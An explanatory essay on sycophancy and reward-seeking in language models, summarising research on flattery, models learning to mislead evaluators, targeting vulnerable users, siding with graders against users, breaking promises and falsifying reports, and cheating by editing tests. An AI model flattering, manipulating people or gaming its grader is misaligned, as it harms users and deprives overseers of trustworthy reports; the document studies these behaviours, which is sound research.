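In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human ratings encourage it. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness, using 23 features such as which answer was more truthful and which fitted the user's beliefs better. Fitting the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people had picked. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being picked by more than about six percentage points,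 and people also favoured truthful answers.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a chatbot. Suppose raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. Under the standard choice formula, flattery then adds ln(56/44), or about 0.24, to an answer's score. If flattery doesn't lower the score in other ways, the chatbot scores highest by flattering every time, not 56% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

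Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023, using 266 misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a message from a user who believed it and compared answers that agreed with the user with answers that corrected him. The agreeing answers had an advantage, because each was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that came with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

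Human raters also mostly preferred corrections that came with explanations, though less reliably when the misconception was harder. These raters weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had less reason to enjoy a response that agreed with those beliefs, but they couldn't look anything up.

Ratings are probably only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training, but some kinds became rarer when Sharma and colleagues picked the answer the reward model scored highest out of up to 32.

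*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. It re-examines three collections of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and accounts for whether what the user said was valid. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. So some of the apparent preference for flattery is a preference for being told you are right when you are. A developer who penalised all agreement would discard good evidence along with bad. The pressure to agree also varied with the subject, the user's openness to correction, and how the researchers had collected the comparisons.

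### Wrong answers that look right

A system could also gain undeserved approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They asked people to judge work the models produced before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code.

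After the coding model was trained, the students approved its programs 14 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote. After the question-answering model was trained on a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, people accepted 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47%. It had become better at supporting a wrong answer with invented statistics and a consistent argument.

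These figures may not be reliable, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead people. But that incentive doesn't show how much ordinary training leads systems to mislead people, and Wen and colleagues' numbers aren't a reliable estimate of it.

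### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update a few days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

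OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions.

People's reactions in the trial were a poor check, because whatever made them click thumbs-up on answers that didn't deserve it would also make them like the new version. The expert testers' unease was less precise, but it wasn't subject to the same error.

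OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI made several changes at once and called its assessment early, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

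### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Flattery may also change the person who gives the feedback. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery is in personal advice. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

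In the 2026 *Science* version of their study, Cheng and colleagues report that the 11 models they tested endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Even the least sycophantic model far exceeded the human rate, according to The Decoder. One user asked whether it was all right to have hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

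Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They set it to endorse what some participants had done, but not what others had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

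Nobody knows who was to blame in those conflicts, so some of the flattered participants may have been right. But the effects were larger in a separate experiment in which 804 people read invented conflicts based on posts where readers had blamed the writer. The live experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of the other chatbot's criticism. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

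A system that learned from these ratings would treat the flattering chatbot as the one that had served people better. It would also interact with the same people again, who would now be more confident in themselves and more eager to return.

### Whose preferences count when preferences change

The usual theory of preference learning has no room for this, because it assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a model that does. They represent everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods, by a variable θ (theta). The system's action *a* can change θ as well as the state of the world *s*, with probabilities

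$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. Somebody has to choose which of these functions to use before a system can maximise reward.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores a day of this at −100, but the first day would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further day at +100. Suppose that a day of being left alone scores 0 and that the system adds up the scores Bob gives each day. Three days of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the 0 for leaving him alone, so the system shows him the conspiracy theories.

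They prove that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a system can permanently change a person, and the changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could. If the system adds up scores as people give them and plans far enough ahead, it will always make the change.

Letting Bob's later self judge everything makes the problem worse. The converted Bob approves even of the first day, so converting him brings a reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human feedback resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

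Judging the system by Bob's initial desires looks safer, because the system isn't rewarded for satisfying desires he acquires later. If Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories, the system doesn't try to interest him in them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the learning starts, the system keeps him one, and steers him back if he begins to have doubts.

This rule can also lead a system to change someone for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

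Carroll and colleagues consider five other rules, each of which has a cost:

| Rule for the system | Cost |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the system | It can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still make Derek a poet |
| Add up scores as people give them, but leave the development of their preferences exactly as it would have been | There may be almost nothing it can do |
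| Look only one step ahead | It is less capable, and may still change people when that pays off at once |
| Use the version of the person that the designer trusts most | The designer has to pick the version |
| Act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

A system that looks only one step ahead would not convert Bob, because converting him brings no benefit until the third day. But if such a system recommended articles, it might choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later. A system that plans further ahead has a reason both to avoid clickbait and to convert Bob.

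The examples are tiny and show only that each rule can fail, not how often it would. They also simplify the learner's task, because it is given every version of Bob and how he would change. A real system would have to learn this from his behaviour as well.

### Education and manipulation

The numbers in Bob's case could also describe a child who scores her first swimming lesson at −100 and every later one at +100. Most people would be glad that someone made her go. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story like this can make the same influence seem desirable, so we may not be able to identify the right rule from the mathematics alone.

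The evidential view suggests also checking whether the influence makes people's desires a better or worse sign of what is good for them. Suppose 60% of the people who would benefit from a course of lessons want it, as do 20% of those who wouldn't. People who would benefit are then three times as likely to want it. If a system gives everyone accurate information about the lessons, these figures might become 90% and 10%, which raises the ratio to 9. If it nags everyone instead, both figures might become 90%, a ratio of 1, and wanting the lessons would no longer be evidence that they are good for someone.

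Now suppose the system nags 1,000 people for whom the lessons would be bad, and the number who want them rises from 200 to 900. A learner that still used the old ratio would count each of the 700 new desires as 3-to-1 evidence for the lessons, even though it had caused all of them.

This test separates Bob from the young swimmer, as long as the conspiracy theories would have convinced Bob whether or not they were true. It is less decisive about Derek, who comes to hate being a poet by living as one. On Railton's account of how experience corrects desires, Derek's aversion is therefore better evidence about his own good than his ambition was. But the ambition might still have been good evidence that his poems were worth writing. As before, the percentages have to come from something other than people's desires.

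### Finding the people who are easiest to mislead

A system can raise its approval by influencing only some of the people it learns from. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded with positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

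This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If an inspector read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was vulnerable, and the inspector might see nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how many real people would fall for such tactics, but it does show that a model trained on user feedback can learn to exploit a weakness that very few users have.

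### Approval as evidence and approval as the goal

Suppose an AI tutor has just explained a theorem to Mara, and the explanation is equally likely to have helped or not. If the tutor only asks whether it helped, she says yes 80% of the time when it did and 20% of the time when it didn't. If the tutor first tells her how clever she is, she says yes 95% of the time whether or not it helped.

A tutor that wants to hear "yes" should praise the student before asking whether she understands the theorem, since praise raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 95%. But a tutor that wants her to understand should ask without praising her. If it then moves on when she says yes and explains again when she says no, it will make the right choice 80% of the time. After praise, it would learn nothing from her answer and choose correctly only half the time. So a learner that treats approval as evidence has a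 reason to avoid producing misleading approval.

The tutor also can't expect to raise its estimate by its choice of question. If it asks plainly, its estimate has a 50% chance of rising to 80% and a 50% chance of falling to 20%, which averages to the 50% it started with. The average is the same if it praises her first. This holds for any learner that updates its probabilities correctly on its own assumptions. Similarly, if reward is evidence, as De Font-Reaulx proposes, people can discount a reward signal when they know that a button caused it.

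This protection depends on the tutor knowing how praise affects Mara's answers. If it assumed that her "yes" was as informative after praise as before, it would have no reason to deceive her, but it would trust her answer too much and move on too soon.

It also matters what the approval is meant to be evidence of. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about her health until she happily eats fast food. Her satisfaction is real, and it correctly indicates what she now prefers. The assistant has succeeded if its goal is to satisfy whatever preferences she ends up with, but changing her mind achieved nothing if its goal is her health and her satisfaction was only meant as evidence of that.

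Engineers who train chatbots usually treat people's choices as evidence when fitting the reward model, but then make its score the goal of training. The reward model doesn't discount that score when the language model learns to inflate it. A developer could therefore accept the evidential view while collecting data and still build a system whose goal is approval. Better ratings, such as those people give in hindsight, make the score harder to inflate, but the system is still trained to raise it.

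### What reinforcement learning did to one model

A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the program that grades the model's code rewards single quotation marks, while users prefer double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If each used the marks its grader supposedly rewarded, a goal of serving users couldn't explain the difference.

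Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt would not have worked as well, because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a model decided to side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices among those three changed much less.

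They also tested honesty. In these documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the other way round. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
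|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The pattern was similar in a second test that pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators.

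Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models on coding tasks, on which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on one feature of coding style. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

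The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with only three alternatives, and something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have influenced the models more. The invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal.

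The grader in these experiments was also a program, not a person. The results are evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please whatever scores it, but they don't show that training on human approval makes a chatbot flatter or manipulate people.

Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite the independent evaluator METR, which detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Neither finding measures how often these models would side with a grader against the people they are supposed to serve.
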